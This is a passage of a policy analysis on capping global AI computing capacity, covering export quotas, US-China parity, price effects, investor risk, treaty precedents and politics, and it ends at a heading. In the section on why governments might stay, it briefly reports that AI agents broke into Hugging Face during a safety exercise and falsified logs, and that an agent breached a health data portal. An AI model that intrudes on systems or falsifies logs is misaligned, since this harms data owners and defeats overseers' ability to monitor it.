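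They also warned that the caps could become obsolete, and later chips support this. Only about 5,600 Rubins, counted at their highest TPP, would fit within the basic quota, and one 14-megawatt data centre could hold them all, based on Nvidia's power figures. ChinaTalk calculates that sites in Johor and neighbouring Batam, in Indonesia, added about 700,000 H100-equivalents from January to October 2026, fourteen times one country's basic quota for three years. BIS set no allocations beyond 2027 because it expected security needs and the industry to change.

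Companies would have had to start complying in May 2025, but that month BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026). The formal repeal came only in November 2026. The country quotas never operated, so they provide no evidence about whether importers would have obeyed them, bargained for larger ones or bought Chinese chips.

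The regulation that repealed the quotas restricts rented capacity instead. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. BIS thus assigns computing to the country of the user's parent company, wherever the chips are located.

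### Parity or a lasting American lead

Equal limits naturally appeal to rivals, though the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set unequal ratios for battleships. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept an agreement on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" (measures to hold China back) and to drop that threat in exchange for a mutual deal. Their Lawfare article concerns the pace of frontier development, but the objection applies at least as strongly to a cap based on existing stock, which would write a seven-to-one disadvantage for China into a treaty.

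China's refusal to accept less than parity would be more credible if it expected to catch up without a treaty, but present trends in chip production suggest it would fall further behind. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output of AI computing capacity could fall from less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to around 1 per cent by 2028 if China cannot obtain foreign memory. If the Chinese government believed this, it might accept less than parity, since its position would otherwise get worse. But it might expect its own industry to do better than Epoch AI estimates, or it might prefer being behind in practice to agreeing to a lower limit in a treaty.

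The US government presents leadership as something to protect. In its statement on rented capacity (BIS, 2026), the Commerce Department calls the United States "the global leader" in advanced computing and says it wants other countries to adopt American technology without using it against US security. Under parity, a government with that aim would have to switch off 6.2 million H100-equivalents so that its main rival could have more.

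American computing power may matter more for running models than for inventing them. According to ChinaTalk, the gap in capability between American and Chinese models is narrower than the gap in hardware, because Chinese companies can follow methods that others have shown to work, train on the outputs of American models, or potentially use stolen weights. But running any of these models at scale still takes chips. Equal inference capacity would therefore remove an American advantage that is hard to copy, and would give a state that had stolen a frontier model more hardware to run it on.

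However, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, calls the US lead fragile because of limited grid capacity, slow permits and political opposition at home, while China is mobilising and the Gulf states are offering developers energy and money. A US government that shared this view might want to lock in today's ratio while it could, but Goldstein and Salib expect China to reject that.

"Permanently" is an important word in their argument, because it leaves room for a treaty that starts unequal and becomes equal. The simplest version would move each country from its existing stock to parity in ten equal steps:

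allowance in year t = existing stock × (1 − t/10) + equal share × t/10

With the figures in the table, the US allowance would fall by 620,000 H100-equivalents a year, and China's would rise by the same amount. After five years the United States would have 11.3 million and China 5.1 million. If chips last five years, about 2.9 million American H100-equivalents would wear out in the first year anyway, so the United States could meet its limit by not replacing all of them. The plan's weakness is that each side has to trust the other to remain in the treaty for ten years. China would accept a smaller allowance at first in return for an equal one later, and the United States might withdraw before the later steps took effect.

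Other countries have reason to object to both versions. In the table they keep 3.6 million H100-equivalents under both existing stock and parity, so a concession to China does not help them. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, an opinion article in the Indian newspaper The Tribune (2026), warns that US-China talks about strategic stability could become an effort to set rules for everyone else. It says India has argued consistently that AI governance must not become a way to freeze the gap in capability. A cap based on existing stock would freeze that gap for a country that has built few data centres.

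The Tribune contrasts the new US–China dialogue on AI with a declaration that leaders from 20 countries and the EU signed in September 2026. The signatories, including Germany, Kenya and Singapore, want common standards and propose that the UN consider a body to verify compliance. The United States and China did not sign, and neither did India, Japan, South Korea or the United Kingdom. Third countries therefore do not form a single bloc. The table suggests that they would also disagree on an allocation rule, since India gains most from allocation by population and the EU from allocation by output.

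Countries such as Malaysia have some bargaining power, because the United States and China could not police a cap without them. China could exceed its limit by renting chips in Malaysia, for example, unless Malaysia recorded who used them. Malaysia cannot yet do this. Its trade minister told Parliament on 1 December 2026, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," and asked the United States for a list of buyers (*Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*, The Straits Times). A government in that position could ask for a larger allowance in return for keeping these records.

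## What would a fixed cap cost as commercial demand grows?

A cap fixed at today's capacity could make computing 1.6 to 3.4 times as expensive after one year as it would be without the cap. This estimate assumes the world's AI hardware would otherwise keep multiplying by 2.6 to 3.4 each year, as it has recently. The low end also assumes customers cut back sharply when prices rise. The gap would widen every year the cap stayed fixed, and the extra money would go to whoever held the permitted chips or the permits to run them.

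### How fast demand is growing

In autumn 2025, Google (2025) reported that its models were processing 7 billion tokens a minute for customers who connect their own software to them. Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) put the figure at more than 16 billion. IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* reported nearly 32 billion by the third quarter of 2026, about 4.6 times as many as a year earlier. These figures all come from the company, which also claims that its Gemini app has a billion users.

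Broader totals have grown faster. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites Google's claim that it processes 1.2 billion tokens a second across all its services, and Exponential View's estimate of about 5 billion a second for all providers. Both totals had been growing about tenfold a year.

A token in a search summary counts the same in these totals as a token in a complex program, so revenue is a useful second measure. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion a year at the start of 2026 to $105 billion a year by August. Some of its figures come from press reports. For sales through cloud platforms, Anthropic records the customer's full payment, while OpenAI records only its own share.

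Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing gives firmer numbers for one company. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September, up from about 950 the year before. Customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much, so the growth did not come only from new customers.

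Growth may be slowing. The AI commentator thezvi cites a Bloomberg figure of $16.8 billion for Anthropic's third-quarter revenue in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 45 per cent more than in the second quarter. Four quarters at that pace would multiply revenue by 4.4.

### How fast supply is growing, and how much of it serves customers

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft will together spend well over $700 billion on expansion in 2026, according to projections in CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens*. Alphabet's capital spending reached $51.4 billion in the third quarter, more than the $42.3 billion in cash from its operations. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in 2024 and again in 2025. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run.

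In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* later put the growth in total computing capacity at 2.6-fold in a year.

Much of this capacity does not serve customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that at most 27 per cent of Anthropic's $8.95 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026 went on serving paying customers. At least 66 per cent went on training, research and internal use, and the rest on free access to Claude, its AI model. Some of the internal use was also inference, because Anthropic's staff run Claude, so inference made up more of the bill than the paying customers' share.

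Internal inference can grow quickly. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently been doubling about every month. Under a cap, this work would compete with customer use for the same chips.

A cap on all AI computing would leave companies some room to serve more customers by training less. If Anthropic had stopped training new models and spent its entire computing budget on serving paying customers, it could have served about 3.8 times as many tokens. With no gain in efficiency, that extra capacity would last about seven months if demand grew tenfold a year, and a little over a year if demand grew threefold.

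### What a binding cap does to the price

A cap binds when operators would run more chips without it. The price of tokens then rises until customers want no more than the permitted chips can produce. Providers cannot ease the shortage by stockpiling because, as *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) explains, nobody can store or resell a token.

How far the price rises depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly customers react to it. If the elasticity is 1, doubling the price halves the number of tokens customers buy. If it is 2, doubling the price cuts purchases to a quarter, and if it is 0.5, purchases fall by only about 30 per cent. In symbols, customers buy

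Q = A × p^(−ε)

where p is the price of a token, ε is the elasticity and A is the level of demand, which grows as people find more uses for AI. The permitted chips can produce K × t tokens, where K is the fixed number of chips and t is the tokens each one produces. Setting the two equal gives

p = (A ÷ (K × t))^(1/ε)

Because K is fixed, the price is multiplied each year by the ratio of growth in A to growth in t, raised to the power 1/ε. If demand at a constant price grows tenfold and tokens per chip triple, that ratio is 3.3. The price then rises 3.3-fold if the elasticity is 1, or about 1.8-fold (the square root of 3.3) if it is 2. The table also includes slower demand growth and a lower elasticity, with tokens per chip tripling in every case.

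| Yearly growth in demand at a constant price | Price change, elasticity 0.5 | Price change, elasticity 1 | Price change, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | × 11 | × 3.3 | × 1.8 |
| 4.6-fold | × 2.4 | × 1.5 | × 1.2 |
| 3-fold | no change | no change | no change |

If the tenfold growth lasted three years, the price would be 37 times as high with an elasticity of 1 and about six times as high with an elasticity of 2.

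When demand only triples, the price of a token stays flat, but customers still pay three times what they would if competition could bring in enough chips. Suppose it costs $10,000 a year to supply a chip, and the chip earns that much when the cap starts to bind. A year later, the chip produces three times as many tokens at the same price, so it earns $30,000. The scarcity price, the amount by which the cap raises the price of computing above the cost of supplying it, is then $20,000 a year per chip.

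If demand grows tenfold and the elasticity is 1, the same chip earns $100,000 and the scarcity price is $90,000. If the elasticity is 2, the chip earns about $55,000 and the scarcity price is $45,000. The $10,000 figure is invented, but the ratios do not depend on it.

If states trade permits, a permit for one chip would sell for about the scarcity price. Governments would collect this money if they auctioned the permits, while companies would keep it if they received their permits free, as in Europe's carbon market. A company that rents chips at a fixed price would keep the gain until its lease ended, when the owner could raise the rent.

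### How much of the rise the cap would cause

Supply is limited even without a treaty, so prices might rise anyway. To isolate the effect of the cap, compare the price in a capped world with the price in an uncapped world at the same moment. Demand and tokens per chip are the same in both, so they cancel out:

price with the cap ÷ price without it = (hardware without the cap ÷ hardware with it)^(1/ε)

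If hardware would grow by a factor of 2.6 to 3.4 in a year without a cap, the cap makes the price after one year 2.6 to 3.4 times what it would otherwise be when the price elasticity of demand is 1, and 1.6 to 1.8 times when it is 2. After three years, the price is 18 to 39 times as high as it would otherwise be with an elasticity of 1, and 4 to 6 times as high with an elasticity of 2.

In the worked example with tenfold growth in demand, supply without a cap would almost exactly keep up, because 3.4 times as many chips, each producing three times as many tokens, would produce 10.2 times as many in total. The cap would therefore account for the whole price rise.

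A cap costs less when chips, memory or power are scarce. If shortages held the growth of uncapped hardware to 1.5-fold a year, the cap could raise the price by no more than half in its first year, at an elasticity of 1. Weak demand would have a similar effect, since companies stop building when a new chip no longer covers its cost. Recent deliveries show little sign of either. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, doubled its shipments of computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026. Its third-quarter shipments came to 2 million H100-equivalents, about a tenth of the world's capacity in May.

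Setting the cap above today's capacity would delay its effects only briefly. At recent growth rates, capacity would reach a cap of three times today's level in about a year, and one of ten times in about two years.

### Which of these numbers are known

Epoch AI's tenfold growth rate is for tokens used while prices were changing, but the formula requires the growth in demand at a constant price. If use grew tenfold while the price halved, and the elasticity was 1, demand at a constant price grew only fivefold. But providers turned away some customers, whose demand is missing from the totals. Epoch AI calls its measures of demand imperfect, partly because nobody outside the companies knows which models produced the tokens.

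Revenue growth is a check on the tenfold rate. If the elasticity is 1, total spending does not depend on the price, because any price rise cuts purchases in proportion. Revenue therefore grows as fast as demand would at a constant price. You and Bye calculate that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was growing 7.5-fold a year in 2026. With tokens per chip tripling, a cap would then raise the price 2.5-fold in a year. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace of 4.4-fold, the rise would be about 1.5-fold. These two companies are not the whole market, but their revenue suggests that a 3.3-fold rise is towards the high end.

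The tripling of tokens per chip is an assumption from the earlier discussion of units. Better hardware has recently provided part of such a gain. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of arithmetic supported about 1.8 times as much agent work. A cap on arithmetic alone would have allowed all of this 1.8-fold gain, but one that also counted memory bandwidth would have allowed less.

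The elasticities are assumptions too. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) ranks customers by price sensitivity but does not measure it. Independent developers and small teams are the most sensitive, followed by consumer chatbots and then business software with built-in AI. Medical diagnosis, industrial robots and self-driving vehicles come last because they need a constant supply. The paper predicts that overall demand will become less elastic as the less sensitive uses grow, which would move it from right to left in the table and make prices swing more when supply falls short.

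### What scarcity looks like now

Anthropic says in its filing that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". The company is describing its own market to investors, but its behaviour earlier in 2026 is consistent with the claim. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic made subscribers' allowances run out faster at peak hours and stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began closing Sora, its video generator, as the number of developers using its coding assistant each week reached four million.

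Google is also short of capacity. Alphabet's finance chief expects the company's use of other firms' data centres to put pressure on its profit margins. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) concludes that even record investment is not buying enough computing to meet full demand, because use is growing faster than costs are falling.

Providers have let queues persist rather than raise prices enough to end them. Anthropic told investors that its Opus 5.5 model, released in September 2026, cost customers about 40 per cent less per task than Opus 5. A company that expects rivals to add capacity has reason to keep prices low and ration use for a while, so that it doesn't lose customers. Under a permanent cap, rivals could not add capacity beyond the limit, so providers would probably rely more on higher prices to ration use.

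A shortage can raise prices sharply, as happened with ordinary computer memory in 2025. One type rose from $110 to $415 between May and December, according to Alderson's personal technology blog. AI chips use a different, more expensive type of memory, which Epoch AI estimates makes up 63 per cent of their component costs, up from 52 per cent in early 2024. Part of that increase could come from fitting more memory to each chip rather than from higher prices.

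Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of what chips are worth to a company that has too few. Its revenue per dollar spent on computing rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Better models and cheaper operation also contributed, so only some of the increase can be due to scarcity.

### Which customers would pay, and which would stop

The customers who cut their AI use the most under a cap are mostly different from those who pay the most for it. Suppose two groups spend the same amount on AI, one with a price elasticity of 2 and the other with a price elasticity of 0.5, and the price doubles. The first group cuts its use to a quarter and spends half as much. The second cuts its use by about 30 per cent and spends 41 per cent more. If the ranking in *AI Token Futures Market* is right, small developers would be in the first group, and hospitals that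 rely on AI for diagnosis would be in the second.

The about 250 organisations that spend at least $10 million a year with Anthropic can protect themselves from price increases by negotiating long contracts and reserving capacity. A small firm that pays the current price for each token would face any increase immediately. Free users are even more exposed. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access cost Anthropic at most $640 million in the first half of 2026. If the same chips could earn several times as much from paying customers, free access would cost Anthropic several times as much in lost sales.

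A cap might leave everyday users with worse AI rather than none. Epoch AI thinks a shortage would not necessarily price them out, because they could move to smaller models, which are improving quickly enough to match today's frontier models before long. The largest models would go to work that justifies their price, such as programming. Epoch AI also estimates that the memory manufacturers will have shipped by the end of 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents that use efficient open models.

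Some customers would stop buying tokens and run models themselves. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that programmers and other heavy users are already doing this as their token costs surge. Ordinary laptops can run the smaller open models, and a cap that left out home computers would still allow this. Running models at home mainly helps people who can afford a good computer and whose work does not need a frontier model.

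### Countries with little capacity

A country with few data centres buys most of its AI from abroad, so it would pay the scarcity price to foreign companies or governments. Suppose it spends $1 billion a year on imported AI services, its demand grows tenfold in a year, and the price elasticity of demand is 1. It would then spend $10 billion a year with or without a cap, but this would buy only three times as many tokens as before under the cap, compared with about ten times as many without it. The extra it pays per token under the cap would go to the foreign holders of capacity.

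Companies that are already short of chips would also struggle to catch up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and that companies like these find it harder to serve many users. Epoch AI doubts that they can make up for a tenfold gap by copying stronger rivals. Under a cap, they could expand only by getting capacity or permits from someone else.

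The allocation rule can reverse the result for poorer countries. In the earlier example, dividing permits by population gave India enough for 3.6 million H100-equivalents. At the invented scarcity price of $20,000, those permits would be worth $72 billion a year, and India could sell any it did not use.

### Investors in unfinished data centres

A binding cap would raise the value of chips that already have permission to run and lower the value of almost everything still under construction. A finished data center without permits could replace an older site, but it could not add to the country's total inference capacity. Much of the money spent on it, including on the power connection and cooling equipment, would be hard to recover.

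Alphabet's accounts list $1.08 trillion of commitments that stretch past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts Anthropic's commitments at $441 billion. A New York Times tally, reported by The Indian Express, reaches $807 billion because it includes conditional agreements. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $46 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

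These plans make sense only if revenue keeps growing, and under a fixed cap it would have to grow through higher prices or more efficient use of the same chips. Who takes any loss would depend on the contracts. It would fall on the data-centre company and its lenders if the customer pays only for capacity it receives, but a customer that has promised to pay regardless would owe money for chips it could not legally run.

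Outside investors carry much of the risk. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) says that the largest AI developers are planning projects costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well above their present profits. Even Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from lenders and $12.4 billion from new shares in the third quarter of 2026. A company that owns many running chips as well as unfinished sites could still gain overall, because the scarcity price would raise its income from the running chips.

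The wider economy would also lose a source of growth. Epoch AI cites a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimate that AI-related investment contributed about one percentage point to US economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025, almost 40 per cent of the total. The loss under a cap would be smaller than that, because companies would still replace worn-out chips and some of the workers and money would move to other projects.

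### Is the demand worth what it costs?

Investors are unsure that companies need all this capacity. Alphabet's shares fell more than 10 per cent after its third-quarter results, and CNA describes investors as worried about both overspending and falling behind. Anthropic made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter of 2026, but had an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year. If a boom would otherwise have ended in empty data centres, a cap would have prevented some of the waste.

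Sales also do not measure what customers produce with AI. Epoch AI cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, and another that some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day on tokens. Neither figure shows how much more work these employees finished. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, in November 2026 the group tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for an employee.

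Companies that are still experimenting with AI may be buying many tokens that add little to their output. These purchases would be among the first that companies dropped as a cap raised prices, so the early losses could be small relative to the fall in use. Later losses would be larger, because each further price rise would end uses that customers value more.

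## Could a cap last against political and commercial pressure?

If demand for AI kept growing at recent rates, a fixed cap would probably fail within a few years unless governments' fear of AI grew about as fast as its commercial value. Some earlier treaties lasted because compliance saved governments money or because industry had a harmless substitute to sell, and neither is true of computing. Looser designs could last longer, but most would allow more AI than a fixed cap. As of late 2026, the US government opposes any slowdown.

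### How the temptation to leave grows

One reason to think a cap would be fragile is the amount of capacity it would forbid. If AI hardware capacity would otherwise triple each year, which is within the range of recent growth, a cap at today's level would block additional capacity equal to twice today's total after one year, eight times after two and 26 times after three.

The profit from breaking the cap also grows. In the earlier example, where demand and tokens per chip both tripled annually, the scarcity price was $20,000 per chip after one year. On the same assumptions, it reaches $80,000 after two years and $260,000 after three. A state that ran a million chips above its limit would therefore gain about $20 billion a year at first and $260 billion a year after three years.

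The benefit of restraint is harder to see, because nobody can observe a catastrophe that a cap prevented. Any reduction in risk also protects every country, including those that cheat, while each country bears the loss from the chips it gives up.

Suppose staying in the treaty is worth $200 billion a year to a country, counting both the lower danger and the reactions of rivals that it avoids. Leaving would at first bring in only $10 billion a year. If the gain from leaving grows at a steady rate while the value of staying does not change, then

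years until leaving pays = log(value of staying ÷ gain from leaving) ÷ log(yearly growth in the gain)

Suppose staying in the treaty is worth 20 times as much as leaving at the start. If the gain from leaving triples every year, leaving becomes the better option after 2.7 years. This takes 7.4 years if the gain grows by half each year.

Governments that expect the treaty to fail would prepare for its end. They could build data centres, connect them to power and leave them empty without breaking a limit on chips. A rival would notice and do the same, and each country's preparations would make it easier for that country to leave.

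Some companies would defend the cap because limited supply would let the owners of permitted chips charge more for computing. New York's taxi owners opposed new licences for a similar reason. But chip owners would also lobby for a larger national allowance, and companies with unfinished data centres would want the cap lifted.

### Why governments might stay

The danger may grow along with the profits, because a chip that does three times as much useful work can also do three times as much harmful work. If the value of staying in the treaty tripled each year, as the gain from leaving does, it would remain 20 times that gain.

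Perceived danger is likely to jump after incidents. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in 2026 and falsified logs to hide their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A worse incident could quickly increase support for a cap, while several years without incidents could reduce it, even if the cap had prevented them.

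Leaving also frees a country's rivals from their limits. Suppose two powers each gain 3 points for a year in which both obey the cap, and 1 point for a year without a treaty. A power that secretly exceeds the cap while the other obeys gains 6 points a year, but the treaty ends as soon as the other finds out.

If inspectors take a year to discover a violation, cheating is worth 7 points over two years and obeying is worth 6. Over three years, obeying is worth 9 points and cheating 8. If inspectors discover the violation after six months, the cheater's first year is worth only 3.5 points, and obeying is worth more even over two years, at 6 points to 4.5. Better verification therefore makes obeying worthwhile even for governments that do not look far ahead.

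But verification cannot preserve a treaty that both governments no longer want. If AI became so profitable that a year without the treaty was worth 4 points, both would prefer to end it, however much they trusted each other. The two arguments therefore differ mainly on whether the danger of unrestricted AI will appear to grow as fast as its value.

### Battleships: the Washington Naval Treaty

In 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. With some exceptions, the five countries also stopped building these ships for ten years, and scrapped dozens that were in service or under construction.

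The treaty limited each cruiser, a smaller type of warship, to 10,000 tons, but it did not limit how many a country could build. The navies responded by building cruisers of about that size. The United States, Britain and Japan closed most of this gap in 1930 with a second treaty, signed in London, which limited their total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

Many Japanese naval officers resented having a lower limit than the United States and Britain. An ultranationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi after his government accepted the London limits. Japan later demanded equality, but the other powers refused. In December 1934, Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave, and the limits ended in December 1936.

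This history supports parts of both arguments. Competition moved into ships that the treaty did not limit, and unequal shares became a reason to leave. Goldstein and Salib's prediction that China would reject permanent second place fits this pattern. But the limits on battleships lasted 14 years among rival powers, which could count each other's large ships fairly easily.

The Washington Naval Treaty's limits on battleships are a poor precedent for a cap on computing, mainly because of cost. Battleships were extremely expensive and earned nothing, so the treaty saved governments money. For years the United States did not build all the ships it was allowed. A cap on computing would forbid capacity that brings in revenue. Battleships also took years to build, so two years' notice gave rivals time to respond, whereas a state with chips in storage and an empty data centre could expand much faster.

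### Carbon emissions: the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 capped the greenhouse-gas emissions of industrialised countries. Canada promised to keep its average emissions from 2008 to 2012 at 6 per cent below their 1990 level. Its emissions rose instead, partly because of growing oil production in Alberta, and in 2009 they were about 17 per cent above the 1990 level.

Canada announced in December 2011 that it would withdraw from the Kyoto Protocol. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, said staying would mean spending about 14 billion Canadian dollars on emission credits from other countries. He also argued that the protocol could not work without the two largest emitters. The United States had never ratified it, and China had no cap under it. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, with a 30 per cent penalty, but Canada avoided this by leaving.

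Canada's withdrawal closely matches the fragility argument, since the cost of compliance grew while the benefits were shared with the whole world. The countries with targets that stayed in met them, some by buying credits. Many met them easily because industry in the former Soviet bloc had collapsed after 1990 and the 2008 recession reduced emissions elsewhere. A computing cap would similarly be easiest to keep if companies didn't want more chips because investment had slumped.

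Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol did not threaten any country's security, so no rival had to respond by raising its own emissions, and the protocol continued without Canada. If the United States left a computing cap, China would have an immediate reason to leave too. The United States would therefore have more to lose by withdrawing than Canada did, but a single withdrawal could also end the treaty.

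### Ozone: the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were common in refrigerators and spray cans and damage the ozone layer. Industrialised countries first agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs. They then tightened the limits and ended almost all production by 1996, and developing countries followed by 2010. Every member of the United Nations joined.

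Companies could sell replacements for CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, had opposed regulation but came to support international limits as it developed other chemicals. People who bought refrigerators did not care which chemical kept their food cold. Richer countries paid for poorer ones to convert their factories, and members of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it.

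The evidence that CFCs were dangerous also became stronger. Scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 and confirmed within a few years that CFCs had caused it. Governments then tightened the limits, and supporters of an AI cap hope the same would happen as evidence of AI's dangers accumulates. When illegal production of one CFC resumed in the 2010s, scientists detected the gas in the atmosphere and traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the authorities there acted.

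Computing has no substitute comparable to the refrigerants that replaced CFCs under the Montreal Protocol, which kept food cold without destroying ozone. A more efficient chip or model gives customers more output under the same cap, but it gives attackers more too. Unlike CFC emissions, hidden computing leaves no trace in the atmosphere for other countries to measure. The protocol's trade restrictions would be easier to copy, because few companies make advanced chips and treaty members could refuse to supply countries that stayed outside.

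### The US–China talks

The United States has the most AI hardware and does not want to limit it. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said the United States led China by a year or more. In November, he said the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology, which his administration calls "super intelligence", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

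Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks the American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This weakens the argument that rising danger will support a cap, because a government that fears its rival's AI more than AI in general may respond to an incident by building more data centres.

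At the September summit, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a further exchange on AI in November. The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the channel is still only an agreement in principle and its scope is unclear. In its account of the meeting, China called for more coordination on AI safety but did not mention American chip controls.

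Bessent said after the talks that the two presidents had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement released afterwards included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

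None of this limits computing capacity, and analysts expect little more for now. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of September may be near the most the relationship can support. He thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

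The US and China are still in conflict over chips. The new US restrictions on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that China threatened countermeasures. The same article says Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both want moderate safety regulations and would work on them together. His opposition to "globalist regulation" may therefore not rule out every agreement.

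American politics could also change. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Yassamin Ansari, a House Democrat, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. But a formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, which would normally require votes from both parties. A president can make some agreements without the Senate, but the next president can more easily leave them. Barack Obama joined the Iran nuclear deal this way in 2015, and Donald Trump left it in 2018.

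### Slower development or less use

Some AI companies want to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between governments. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that frontier development needs to be paced. In November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned against handing society over to AI and urged researchers to leave their "default path".

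A company can support calls for more careful development of new models while selling as much inference as possible. Slower development could even help its finances, because each model would earn money for longer before a better one replaced it. A cap on inference capacity would limit its sales and leave expensive data centres unused, so companies' support for slower development is weak evidence that they would accept a cap.

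Public opinion also favours slower development. In a poll by The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, 64 per cent of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the pace was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

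People who gave that answer may still want unlimited, cheap use of existing models. A cap on all AI computing could frustrate them, because it would make those models more expensive to use while still letting companies train new ones on their permitted chips. A limit on training would match their answer more closely.

Another result in the poll is more favourable to a cap on use. About eight in ten adults consider it extremely or very important for the government to protect workers. Scarce and expensive inference would limit how many jobs AI could do at once, so a government could present a cap as protection for workers. But most adults also consider economic growth highly important, and a cap would probably slow it. Pollsters could test support better by asking people whether they would accept higher prices or a monthly limit on their own use.

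Texas has shown that opposition to data centres can halt construction, at least briefly. The National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026) describes how Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, paused new grid connections for large electricity users in August 2026. In September, he told state agencies to stop issuing permits to data centres until the grid operator had finished an audit. He was concerned about grid reliability, household electricity bills and water, rather than dangerous AI.

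The August pause had large gaps. According to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers* (2026), the grid operator could refuse connections only to data centres requesting at least 75 megawatts, and the pause did not cover sites with their own power plants. Based on Nvidia's power figures, a site just below 75 megawatts could hold Rubin chips equivalent to about 260,000 H100s.

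Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that by 18 November the audit was complete and the state's environmental regulator had resumed its reviews. The regulator had already approved an air pollution permit for a $24 billion SpaceX data centre. By then, Abbott had lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who promised an immediate moratorium on data centres until lawmakers agree on stricter rules.

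The pause restricted new construction but did not limit the use of chips already running. Much of the support for it might disappear if data centres paid for their own power lines and used less water. A government that wanted a lasting cap could gain allies among people who oppose data centres near their homes, but many of them would not object to the same chips running somewhere else.

### Letting the cap change

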